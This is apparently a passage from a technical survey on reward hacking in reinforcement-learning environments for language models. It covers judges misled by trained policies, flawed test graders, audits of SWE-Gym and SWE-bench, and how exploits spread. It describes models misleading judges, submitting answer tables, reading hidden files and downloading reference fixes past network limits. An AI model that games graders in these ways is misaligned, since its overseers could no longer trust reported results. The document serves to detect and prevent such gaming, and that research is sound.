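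Liu and colleagues found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with reasoning judges, had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what users asked. It did so in all 100 examples they inspected, so the reasoning judges were not the solution they had appeared to be. The model's answers also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge, the model scored 89.6%, higher than several much more capable models. Changing the gold judge's instructions didn't stop the deception.

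A high score from a second judge is therefore weak evidence of quality if both judges have the same flaw. Someone has to read the answers, especially those from late in training, when the policy has had the most time to find such flaws. Brown recommends testing the environment itself with short training runs and watching for changes in behavior as well as reward.

Planting a weakness on purpose also helps, because the researcher then knows what the policy might exploit and can check whether a detection method finds it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed that gives a judge known biases. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in experiments with planted biases, policies exploited six of eight, after 68 to 478 training steps. They took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task.

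### Simulated users

An environment for conversations also has to simulate the other person. In the customer-service benchmark Tau-Bench, a language model plays the customer. Barber and Denain's interviewees reported growing interest in training models for such exchanges, so the quality of simulated users matters for training as well as testing.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to replace the simulated customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. They also had 31 language models play the same customers, and used GPT-5.2 as the customer service agent throughout.

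The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier than people did. These models gave more information at the start, complained less and were unusually polite. For example, 49% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite language, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%. An agent trained with such customers would get little practice asking for a missing order number or calming someone down.

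Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behavior, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, and four models made to imitate people did worse than most. In a small trial, a prompt that described how real customers behave made some habits more lifelike but lowered the overall index from 70.9 to 64.6.

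Scores from the program that grades Tau-Bench also differed from people's judgments. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. The program can reject a valid solution because it checks for a particular final database, while a participant may overlook a mistake in a booking.

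### Whether simulated people are good enough

The obvious objection to this research is that simulated people may share preferences that few humans have, and a policy can learn to satisfy those preferences instead of human ones. Good average agreement between simulated and real people offers limited protection, because researchers usually measure it on ordinary answers. Training then moves the policy toward unusual answers, on which the two may disagree far more.

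Defenders of simulation reply that many controlled comparisons would be too expensive to run without it. At AlpacaFarm's prices, evaluating one model on 805 prompts would cost $242 with human annotators and about $10 with simulated ones. For an experiment with 100 trained models, like Li's comparison of DPO variants, the totals would be $24,200 and just under $1,000. Simulated users can also repeat a task without remembering the previous attempt, although the hosted model behind them may change between versions.

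The evidence on agreement is better for single answers than for conversations:

| What the study compared | Models compared with people | People compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers (Dubois and colleagues) | 65% | 66% |
| Whether an answer meets a rubric's criterion (Mahmoud and colleagues) | 79–81 out of 100 | Similar |
| Behavior and ratings of customers (Zhou and colleagues) | 76.0 out of 100 at best | 92.7 out of 100 |

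The rows use different measures, so results can be compared only within a row. The human groups were also narrow. AlpacaFarm used 16 crowdworkers, selected partly because they agreed with the researchers, and Zhou and colleagues' participants were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a role. Real customers with their own money at stake might differ from simulated ones even more than these participants did.

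Simulated feedback is a reasonable basis for early comparisons of methods, because AlpacaFarm's rankings closely matched those from human feedback. It is a much weaker basis for trusting a finished model, since training with AlpacaFarm's own simulator produced a model that people liked no better than the starting one. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to check whether the ranking holds.

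## Checking that the grader rewards correct work

A program that runs tests can make grading mistakes, even though it looks safer than a simulated annotator. A *false positive* is wrong work that the grader accepts, and a *false negative* is correct work that it rejects. The earlier calendar task has tests for the years 2000, 2024 and 2100. A model could treat 2100 as a special case, leave 2200 wrong and still earn a reward of 1. If a hidden test also required an exact error message, a model could fix the leap-year rule but earn 0 because it worded the message differently.

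Different graders tend to err in different directions. According to *Checking the Checkers*, programs that compare mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, for example by treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different. On a set of competition problems, one such program produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while an LLM judge produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Settings also matter, since four configurations of common answer checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in other forms. Software tests err in both directions, and most of the detailed evidence on grader errors comes from them.

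### Three checks before training

Three simple checks catch the most obvious faults:

1. Grade the untouched starting state. It must fail, or a model could earn the reward by doing nothing.
2. Apply the reference fix and grade the result. It must pass, or the reward may be out of reach.
3. Repeat both runs in fresh sandboxes. The results must agree.

The third check takes many runs. If a test depends on timing and fails 10% of the time on correct code, it will pass three runs in a row 73% of the time, and a developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fail.

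Prime Intellect ran these checks on several public collections of coding tasks. It retried failures up to ten times to separate unstable tests from tasks that never work, and made a second independent pass to find results that changed.

| Collection | Tasks before | Tasks after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 15% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 53% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2% |
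| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1% |

Besides the broken containers and do-nothing passes, the removed tasks had outdated expected outputs or unstable tests. Not all of these problems are faults in the grader. Most of the 56 tasks removed from R2E-Gym had tests sensitive to timing or network access, and some of those tasks might work in another laboratory's sandboxes.

Prime Intellect sells the sandboxes in which it ran the checks, but outsiders can verify the results using its lists of removed tasks. However, the total of 365,000 tasks advertised in its catalog still includes all 4,703 Multi-SWE training tasks, 2,471 of which failed the checks.

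### Why a correct fix can still fail

The three checks grade only two versions of the code, the original and the reference fix. In a mined task, the reference fix comes from the same pull request as the tests, so it contains whatever names, messages and return formats those tests require. A model that sees only the issue and the code may solve the problem differently and fail the tests.

Prime Intellect acknowledges that running the reference fix can't reveal this kind of fault. The checks also miss most false positives, because the only wrong program they try is the untouched code, and the tests might accept many others.

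### Auditing SWE-Gym with alternative fixes

To show that a test rejects correct work, someone has to write a different correct fix and run it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, did this for SWE-Gym, the collection of 2,438 Python tasks described earlier. They set aside duplicates and unusable tasks, which left 2,265, and audited them as follows:

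1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read the issue and the tests that a fix has to make pass. They flagged any *assertion*, a line that checks one result, that might reject a correct fix. Neither model knew how often other models had solved the task.
2. If either model flagged an assertion, coding agents built on both models wrote alternative fixes. Each fix followed the issue but differed from the reference in the flagged detail.
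3. The agents ran the hidden tests on these fixes. A task counted as having a false negative only if a flagged assertion rejected a fix that its author considered a reasonable reading of the issue.
4. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the two models disagreed or were unsure, each model reviewed the other's fix and they debated the result. This cleared 171 of the tasks.

Running the code proves that a test rejects a particular fix, but a model still judges whether that fix is correct. Two of the researchers therefore examined 45 flagged assertions without knowing the verdicts. For 33 of them, both agreed that neither the issue nor the repository settled what the test required. So some of the verdicts are probably too harsh, particularly for tasks that models sometimes solve, where the researchers agreed with 25 of 37. The audit seems to have missed few faults. When Zhang and colleagues ran the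 full procedure on 79 tasks that had passed, they found false negatives in two.

Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions the models judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a correct fix. About half of these cases involved behavior not requested in the issue. Unspecified interfaces, exact wording and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

The faults were concentrated in tasks that looked hard. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted each of 512 sampled tasks eight times. Of the tasks it failed every time, 74% had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it solved between one and seven times. Including tasks that the researchers repaired raises these shares to 83% and 28%. Labels from human annotators in a separate project show a similar contrast, 61% against 21%.

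A pass rate of zero is therefore poor evidence that a task is difficult. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees would keep unsolved tasks in the hope that the model learns to solve them later. That hope would mostly be misplaced in SWE-Gym, where the model earned a reward during training in only 0.8% of its attempts at the flawed tasks it had never solved.

Adding a sentence is sometimes enough to repair a task. One issue asked for an error when a user removes a permission that doesn't exist, but the test also required an exact error message. After the researchers added that message to the issue, the Qwen model succeeded in seven of eight attempts, up from none. Most repairs were harder because the added text must not give away the solution, and only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the researchers' checks. They released the remaining 1,087 tasks as SWE-Gym-Verified.

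### A mislabelled group of eight

One flawed task, from the data-analysis library pandas, is to add a warning that appears when a program uses an outdated way of loading data. The hidden test accepts only the original developer's wording, which the issue doesn't specify.

In one group of eight training rollouts, every attempt added a warning. Two used the expected text and passed, four failed only the test that checks this text, and two failed other tests. Suppose the four are correct apart from the wording and the last two are wrong. The table shows the standard GRPO advantages with correct labels, with the labels the tests gave, and with one false positive, where the tests accept all six correct fixes and one wrong one.

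| Attempt | Correct labels | Four false negatives | One false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct fixes with the expected text | +0.58 | +1.73 | +0.38 |
| Four correct fixes with other text | +0.58 | −0.58 | +0.38 |
| First wrong fix | −1.73 | −0.58 | +0.38 |
| Second wrong fix | −1.73 | −0.58 | −2.65 |

With the actual labels, the four correct fixes receive the same penalty as the two wrong ones. The two attempts that happened to match the text get three times the advantage they should, so the model mostly learns to reproduce a sentence. Zhang and colleagues trained with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which means the advantage of the four fixes goes from +0.25 to −0.25. In the last column, a wrong fix gains a small positive advantage, but the correct fixes still have a positive advantage too.

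The assumption about the four attempts is roughly right. In the two training runs with detailed records, 15 attempts at this task failed only the wording test, and 11 of them passed when the researchers removed the check on the text.

Another task rewarded the model for going beyond the request. The issue specified a change to one function, but a test also required the same change to a second function. Of 40 recorded attempts, 30 made the change as specified and received no reward. The only attempt that received a reward had changed both functions.

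### Training on the audited tasks

To find out whether the audit improves training, Zhang and colleagues trained the Qwen model with GRPO on four sets of 512 tasks. They trained it three times on each set and tested it on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% ± 2.1 | 53.5% ± 2.1 |
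| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% ± 2.1 | 51.4% ± 3.0 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% ± 1.1 | 56.2% ± 1.3 |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% ± 1.0 | 57.3% ± 3.7 |

The audited tasks led to scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than the original tasks did. The two sets had the same number of tasks and nearly the same difficulty, and they shared 314 tasks. On each benchmark, the scores of the better runs with original tasks overlapped with those of the weaker runs with audited tasks, but averaged over both benchmarks, all three runs with audited tasks scored higher than all three with original tasks.

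This is good evidence for a modest benefit, though it comes from one model, one collection and three runs per set. The audited set had fewer misleading rewards, but it also had never-solved tasks that were solvable, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

Many developers filter by pass rate, dropping tasks that the model never solves, but this keeps the flawed tasks that affect training most. In training with the original set, flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied 19.5% of the groups whose rewards differed. Flawed tasks that the model never solved made up 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of those with differing rewards, so they wasted computation but taught the model almost nothing.

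Training on the filtered set, which drops the never-solved tasks, gave an average gain of 0.9 points over the untrained model, compared with 1.4 for the original set and 3.9 for the audited set. The filtered set's average is low because of one bad run, without which it would have been 2.3. The audited set's advantage over the filtered set is more robust, remaining at least 1.6 points whichever run is excluded.

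### Adding tests against wrong patches

Zhang and colleagues also looked for false positives among patches that passed the audited tasks' tests. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models judged it incorrect and a script confirmed their judgment. The script had to produce the same output with the original code and the reference fix but a different output with the patch, which shows that the patch broke something that used to work.

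This rule classified 26.1% of 1,854 passing patches as wrong. For another 37.3%, the models did not agree on a rating of correct. The rule also misses patches that solve only part of the problem without breaking anything.

The researchers turned the scripts into 493 new tests for 143 of the 512 audited tasks. The new tests caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of training patches. Training with them lowered the reward on those 143 tasks by about 13 points but did not detectably improve the benchmark scores, which changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs.

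The reward was lower because the new tests were harder to pass, not because the model had become worse. When the researchers applied the new tests to patches from the runs without them, the reward fell by about as much. The model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often in the two runs they compared, so it had hardly learned to avoid the mistakes.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the new tests covered only 28% of the tasks and missed most of the wrong patches. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so a model that learned to write fewer of them might not score higher. Zhang and colleagues mention a concurrent project, Arctic-SWE, that reported a gain from stronger tests on 4,889 tasks, though only from single runs.

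### Rajan's search for wrong patches

A more direct way to find weak tests is to ask a model to pass them without solving the problem. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this with 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Rajan gave the model the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, then ran the patches it wrote in each task's container. Another model then wrote scripts to compare the passing patches with the reference fix on 6 to 12 inputs.

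| Attacking model | Tasks with a passing patch that differed from the reference | Tasks where it differed on a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. The large difference between the two models shows that a rate like this depends as much on the attacker as on the tests, so it means little unless the attacker is named.

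The second column is the safer measure of the share of tasks that accept a wrong patch. People often use the first column for this, but it can include tasks where the patch differs from the reference and is still a valid solution. The last row is the closest to training because a model in training doesn't see the reference fix, although it doesn't see the hidden tests either. The sample is also narrow, since it consists of the first tasks in the dataset and covers only two projects, astropy and Django.

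Most of the weaknesses were familiar. The tests covered too few inputs, so a patch could pass by handling only those, or they ran under conditions that a patch could detect.

Comparing each patch with the reference fix changed the results considerably. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported a rate of 28.6%, and *Checking the Checkers* still gives nearly the same figure. In the November revision, Rajan found that three of the 14 tasks counted as vulnerable had passed only with the reference fix. When Sonnet 5.5 worked without the excerpt, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the correct fix, although the prompt had asked for a wrong one. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct fix.

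An attack shows what the tests would allow, which may be far from what models normally do. Rajan therefore also examined patches that had passed their tests and become training examples for SWE-agent-LM, a model trained on SWE-smith tasks. Of 873 patches, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case in the issue. A model reviewed these differences and judged many harmless, such as results in a different order, but considered 6.9% of the 873 patches wrong. In other model reviews, the share was between 6.4% and 10.5%. In a newer set of training examples from NVIDIA, the rate was 2.3%.

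Zhang and colleagues' figure of 26.1% is much higher partly because they counted damage anywhere in the program, while Rajan reviewed only differences on cases that the issue describes. The two studies' patches also came from different models and tasks.

### Tests that repair tests

Having a model write extra tests can replace false positives with false negatives. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the 105 model-written repair tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix, so they would have rejected correct work. Their faults included wrong import paths and assertions that contradicted the program's documentation.

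An LLM judge could not replace running the tests. In the version without an execution check, the judge classified seven of eight vulnerable tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running those tests confirmed only one repair.

A new test must pass on the reference fix and fail on the wrong patch it is meant to catch. Rajan later used this rule to obtain working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-agent-LM data. A test that passes on the reference fix may still reject other correct fixes, so Zhang and colleagues also required each new test to accept every known patch for the task except those they had identified as false positives.

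For tasks that produce data instead of code, a developer can deliberately corrupt the reference answer and check whether the grader rejects it. Rajan scaled, shuffled and truncated the reference outputs of 40 scientific tasks, or filled them with invalid values. Five graders gave full marks to a clearly wrong output. This method needs no attacking model, and it found weaknesses that the attacks had missed.

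### The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Human screening can also miss flawed tests. People had screened the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for tests that might reject valid solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 hard tasks from the benchmark. According to Rajan, at least 59.4% of them had such tests, which is about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the whole benchmark. The rate among the other 362 tasks is probably lower, since flawed tests are one reason a task looks hard.

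In July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. The benchmark's developers then repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks for a second version. Rajan's attacks still produced wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

These faults limit how precisely the two benchmarks can measure progress. They probably matter less in comparisons of models tested on the same tasks, such as Zhang and colleagues', but only if the faults affect every model in the same way.

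### Which error does more harm

The simplest theory assumes that a grader errs at random. A correct attempt then earns a reward with probability 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong attempt earns one with probability equal to the false-positive rate. The difference between them is

J = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, in GRPO, the average advantage of correct attempts exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the grader's rewards. The model therefore learns to be correct if J is positive, learns nothing if J is 0, and learns to be wrong if J is negative.

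Both kinds of error lower J equally, but they affect σ differently. The table applies the formula to a grader with no errors and to graders with a 30% rate of one error or the other:

| Share of attempts that are correct | Gap with no errors | Gap with 30% false negatives | Gap with 30% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 4.6 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

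On a hard task, nearly all attempts are wrong, so a grader that accepts 30% of the wrong ones hides the few real successes. On an easy task, most attempts are correct, so false negatives do more damage. On hard tasks, false negatives also reduce the share of groups with an accepted correct attempt, an effect the formula leaves out. With a true pass rate of 5%, about 34% of groups of eight contain a correct attempt, but if the grader rejects 30% of correct attempts, only about 25% contain one that it accepts.

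In experiments with random grading errors, false negatives and false positives had only slightly different effects. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test on programming problems in which J was 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when the grader made no errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the highest test reward was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with the rates reversed. Nearly all the settings in that paper had only one run, and it warns that its results don't establish which kind of error is worse in general.

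Real graders rarely err at random. A test that accepts a certain wrong program will accept it every time, so the error doesn't average out. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in a grader for sums of decimal numbers. When the grader rejected correct answers in a common format, the model learned to avoid the format and eventually reached almost the same accuracy as with a perfect grader. When the grader accepted answers that were nearly right, almost every attempt earned a reward by about step 50, and accuracy plateaued at a lower level. Some other false positives made accuracy collapse because the model learned to trigger them.

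These results suggest that false negatives are almost harmless, yet removing them in SWE-Gym produced a gain. This is probably because a model can learn to avoid one bad format when the same rule applies to every task, but it can't learn in advance the names and messages that SWE-Gym's tests check for, which differ in each task. Work on mathematics also suggests that false negatives hurt training. According to *Checking the Checkers*, one group found that 38.5% of the answers its checker had rejected were correct. Correcting these errors raised the trained model's score from 51.8 to 54.5.

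*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best test of naturally occurring false positives, using 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with the original tests, about three per problem, and five times with about 105 generated tests per problem. Each run lasted 400 steps, and Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new problems, the model trained with the generated tests was only 0.20 points better, and the analysis ruled out an advantage of more than about 0.75 points.

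The weak tests had mostly rewarded mistakes that the model was already making, and those mistakes did not become more common during training. Two other small models gave similar results. The finding may not hold for longer training, or for larger models that are better at finding out what a grader will accept.

For ordinary coding tasks, the evidence so far favors fixing false negatives first if the aim is a better model. Removing them produced a measurable gain in SWE-Gym, while stronger tests did little in either experiment. Fixing false positives becomes more urgent when a model can use the same trick on many tasks, or when someone wants to use the training reward to measure ability. In the MBPP experiment, a reader who saw only the training reward would have thought the weaker tests produced the better model.

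### What the checks cost

Running the untouched code and the reference fix takes only computing time, and Prime Intellect's software does both with one command. Zhang and colleagues' audit cost at least $1.30 per task for language models, not counting the GPT agents' work. That is far less than the hundreds of dollars or more that companies pay for a task.

Discarding flawed tasks can cost far more than finding them. Fewer than half of the audited SWE-Gym tasks remained at the end. A company that paid $1,000 for each task would want to repair as many as possible, but manual repair is slow. The second version of SWE-bench Pro took 404 hours of engineers' time, or about 50 minutes for each task they repaired or retired.

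Cheaper checks may be good enough for some purposes. In the SWE-Gym audit, Claude's judgment from reading the tests once, without running anything, matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's matched it on 95%. Nobody has yet tested whether removing tasks on that basis improves training as much as the full audit does. Rajan's comparison of the 873 SWE-agent-LM patches with their reference fixes cost $45.88, or about five cents per patch.

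For short programming problems, a developer can generate a few solutions to each before training and look for ones that pass the usual tests but fail a stronger set. With 16 solutions per problem, Zhang could predict fairly well which problems would later reward wrong code (the rank correlation was 0.80). In mathematics, a developer can correct the rewards during training. *Checking the Checkers* describes a method in which a small language model rechecks only the answers that the answer checker has rejected. This raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer, although the small model's false-positive rate is unknown.

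## Finding and limiting reward hacking during training

An audit before training measures how often a grader accepts wrong work. Training can change this rate, because the algorithm reinforces whatever earns a high reward, including a trick that worked by accident. The mistakes in the MBPP experiment did not spread this way, but a trick that is rare at first and works on many tasks can do much more damage.

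### How a rare exploit spreads

Suppose a model can't solve a set of hard tasks, but 1% of its attempts happen to exploit a flaw in the grader. With 64 tasks and eight attempts at each, a training step contains about five exploits. In about 92% of these groups of eight, every attempt fails, so the model learns nothing from them. Nearly all the other groups contain one exploit and seven failures. The exploit has an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight, and the update makes it more likely.

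If each step raised the odds of the exploit by 20%, it would spread as follows:

| Training step | Attempts with the exploit | Groups of eight with at least one exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 8% |
| 10 | 6% | 38% |
| 20 | 28% | 93% |
| 30 | 71% | Nearly 100% |

The constant 20% is a simplification. Real growth would probably start more slowly, because few groups contain the exploit at first, and slow again once most attempts use it.

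Correct solutions in the same group reduce how strongly the exploit is reinforced. If two other attempts solve the task properly, all three passing attempts have an advantage of +1.29, so the exploit gets about half as much reinforcement as before, and each correct solution gets as much as the exploit. Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare exploit. At the starting rate of 1%, 47% of groups of 64 would contain at least one.

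### Faulty rewards and training dynamics

The usual explanation for reward hacking is that the reward is misspecified. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes the reward as an imperfect measure of what the designer wants. Optimization can then lead the model to exploit the reward's flaws instead of learning the intended skill, so the obvious remedy is to improve the reward.

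Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), published in May, adds that the same flaw can lead to very different amounts of hacking depending on the training dynamics. To test this, the researchers planted a harmless flaw. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote short texts that had to follow rules, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. A program checked the rules and calculated a visible reward. The model also earned a hidden reward if its text contained the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned:

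reward = (1 − w) × visible + w × hidden

Here w is the weight of the hidden reward. The researchers kept the prompt and the hidden reward the same and changed how the program scored the rules:

| Scoring of the rules | Visible reward during training | Steps until the hidden reward reached 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All rules required | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
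| Any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | 0.67 → 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | 0.72 → 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking spread fastest when the model could not improve its visible reward, either because the rules were too hard or because it already had the maximum. In those cases, rewards differ between attempts only because of the hidden word. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of these rewards, so even a tiny weight w affects training as much as a large one.

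One attempted fix made the problem worse. The researchers added a rule against the letter "v", which appears in "silver". This made the visible reward harder to raise, and the model began to optimize the hidden one instead.

In a separate test, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the researchers rewarded a different word in each run. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that no starting rate is low enough to be safe, but the lowest rates are very uncertain. All the published rates are multiples of 1/640 after rounding, which suggests that "Tuesday" had appeared in only one of 640 stories. A real exploit that takes many coordinated steps could also be far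 rarer than any one word.

The two explanations are compatible. The hidden reward is a faulty specification, and without it training would not have rewarded the model for writing "silver". Training dynamics help explain when a model exploits a flaw, which matters because developers rarely find every flaw in advance.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when reward hacking began in 325 training runs on programming problems with two known loopholes. They defined its onset as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts exploited a loophole. Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach this onset sooner. Hacking began earlier with more attempts per task, and its onset varied between repeated runs with the same settings. Starting with easy tasks, a common practice, also led to earlier hacking than many other task orders. This may be because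 it concentrates the hard tasks, where correct solutions are rare, late in training.

Researchers built a simulator that tracks the probability that an attempt at each task will be correct, a hack or something else, and how reinforcing one task affects the others. They fitted it to ten runs of a small model, then used it to predict when hacking would begin in a larger model in eight new settings. The typical error in the predicted median onset was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each setting.

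The researchers used the simulator to choose four task orders, which delayed hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four other orders. Some of this gain arose because one of the other orders was designed to put the tasks most prone to hacking early. The simulator needs a detector for each hack, so it can't predict when a hack that nobody has noticed will begin.

### What a model learns before it hacks

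The hacking rate can stay low while the model is learning what it needs to exploit the grader. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems graded by an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses. They measured real success with a complete set of tests that did not affect training.

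At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each solved the problem, whether the grader would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. Two other models scored the answers. Scores passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27 for the first question, step 47 for the second and step 103 for the third. Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least 25% of attempts in two consecutive evaluations, began only at about step 164. The real success rate peaked at 49% near step 100 and eventually fell to 12%, while the training reward rose to 0.86.

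The answers improved predictions of later hacking. Checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5% of attempts but scored high on all three questions had an average hacking rate of 37% twenty steps later. Checkpoints that already hacked in 15% to 30% of attempts but had low scores averaged 25% after the same interval.

Correcting the reward suppressed the hacking but did not remove what the model had learned. When Beigi and colleagues switched to the complete tests, hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the scores on the three questions hardly changed. After 80 steps, they restored the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps. The experiment covers only three known weaknesses in one kind of grader, so the timing may differ elsewhere. OpenAI has also found explicit reasoning about graders in training checkpoints of several frontier models.

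### Environments with planted flaws

Planting a flaw, as with the biased judges described earlier, also makes hacking easier to measure, because the software can log every use of the flaw. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a simulated file system to text games such as Wordle. Depending on the game, the file system contained a hidden file with the answer, source code with a bug the player could exploit, the opponent's instructions, or a file that could change what the opponent saw.

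Across 12 finished models, the average hacking rate was 34.8% for the bug, 17.5% for reading the opponent's instructions, 12.7% for the hidden answer and 3.8% for interfering with the opponent. The models' overall averages ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate on one kind of flaw poorly predicted its rate on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bug in 8% of trials, the lowest rate of any model, but read the opponent's instructions in 34.3%.

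In most cases, models hacked more often as the games became harder. This fits Prime Intellect's results, although Roth and colleagues did not train the models. Their detector can overcount hacks, because it counts any reading of the hidden file as a hack, even if the model then solved the puzzle without using what it read. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the same method to command-line tasks, which are closer to the work that developers train models to do.

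*Countdown-Code* (2026) used a test environment to study hacking during training. Two of eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then took models that had not learned to hack and fine-tuned them on examples that included some hacking. Most of these models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two Qwen models eventually did so in over 96% of attempts. The hacking rate of a Llama model of similar size stayed near zero. Developers who turn successful rollouts into fine-tuning examples should therefore check whether those rollouts succeeded by hacking.

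### An audit of 147 environments

Real environments contain flaws that nobody planted. Zarov and colleagues checked their environments before training Avalon-M1, the model that works in teams of up to nine agents, but found many of the flaws only when the agents began to exploit them. They ran a new audit every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions across 147 environments. Each audit included four kinds of checks:

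1. **Basic rules.** No session should have two final results, an infinite reward or a result accepted after it ended.
2. **Failures.** The researchers counted the sessions lost to software errors.
3. **Suspicious actions.** They searched for attempts to read grading files, look up later versions of the code or download it from public sites. They also searched the feedback for text that resembled the reference answer.
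4. **Scores.** Many sessions with exactly the same score suggested that a constant answer was earning credit. For the three best sessions in each environment, the researchers rebuilt the submitted work and checked what it did.

They made 305 fixes to 114 environments. These are the main kinds of flaw that allowed hacking, and some environments had more than one:

| Flaw | Environments | Repair |
|---|---|---|
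| Feedback or error messages revealed reference answers or hidden tests | 60 | Return only correctness, scores and counts |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 | Correct the score for chance |
| Work meant to be original relied on existing software | 15 | Inspect the source and the build |
| Files, project history or websites contained the solution | 14 | Add tests only for grading, remove later history and restrict the network |
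| The submission contained a table of answers to public cases | 2 | Generate new cases for every build |

Several well-known public collections had such flaws in the versions the researchers used. SWE-Gym's project history included the reference fix, and SWE-rebench V2's feedback included the names of hidden tests. A model trained on either could have earned rewards without learning to repair code.

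Answer tables were rare but could be very effective. One team of agents was asked to build a compiler but submitted a program containing a table of stored outputs for the public test cases. It scored 1,247, while the best compiler built without cheating scored 289. The grader changed names and spacing in the test cases to catch this kind of cheating, but the table still matched all 518 altered cases.

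Constant answers are easier to spot and to fix. In one environment, 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly the same score, 75% of the best honest result, because giving the same response to every case was usually right. If 93 of 100 programs should fail and seven should pass, always answering "fail" is right 93% of the time. One repair was to score answers with Youden's J, which adds the shares of correct answers in the two classes and subtracts 1. The constant answer then scores 0/7 + 93/93 − 1 = 0, and random guessing also averages 0.

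Blocking one reward hack often led the agents to another. After the researchers removed the project history from one coding collection, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or the fix from the internet. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Blocking the whole network would have prevented legitimate installations, so the researchers allowed only certain addresses and tightened the rules once the sandbox was ready. Some countermeasures also blocked legitimate work.

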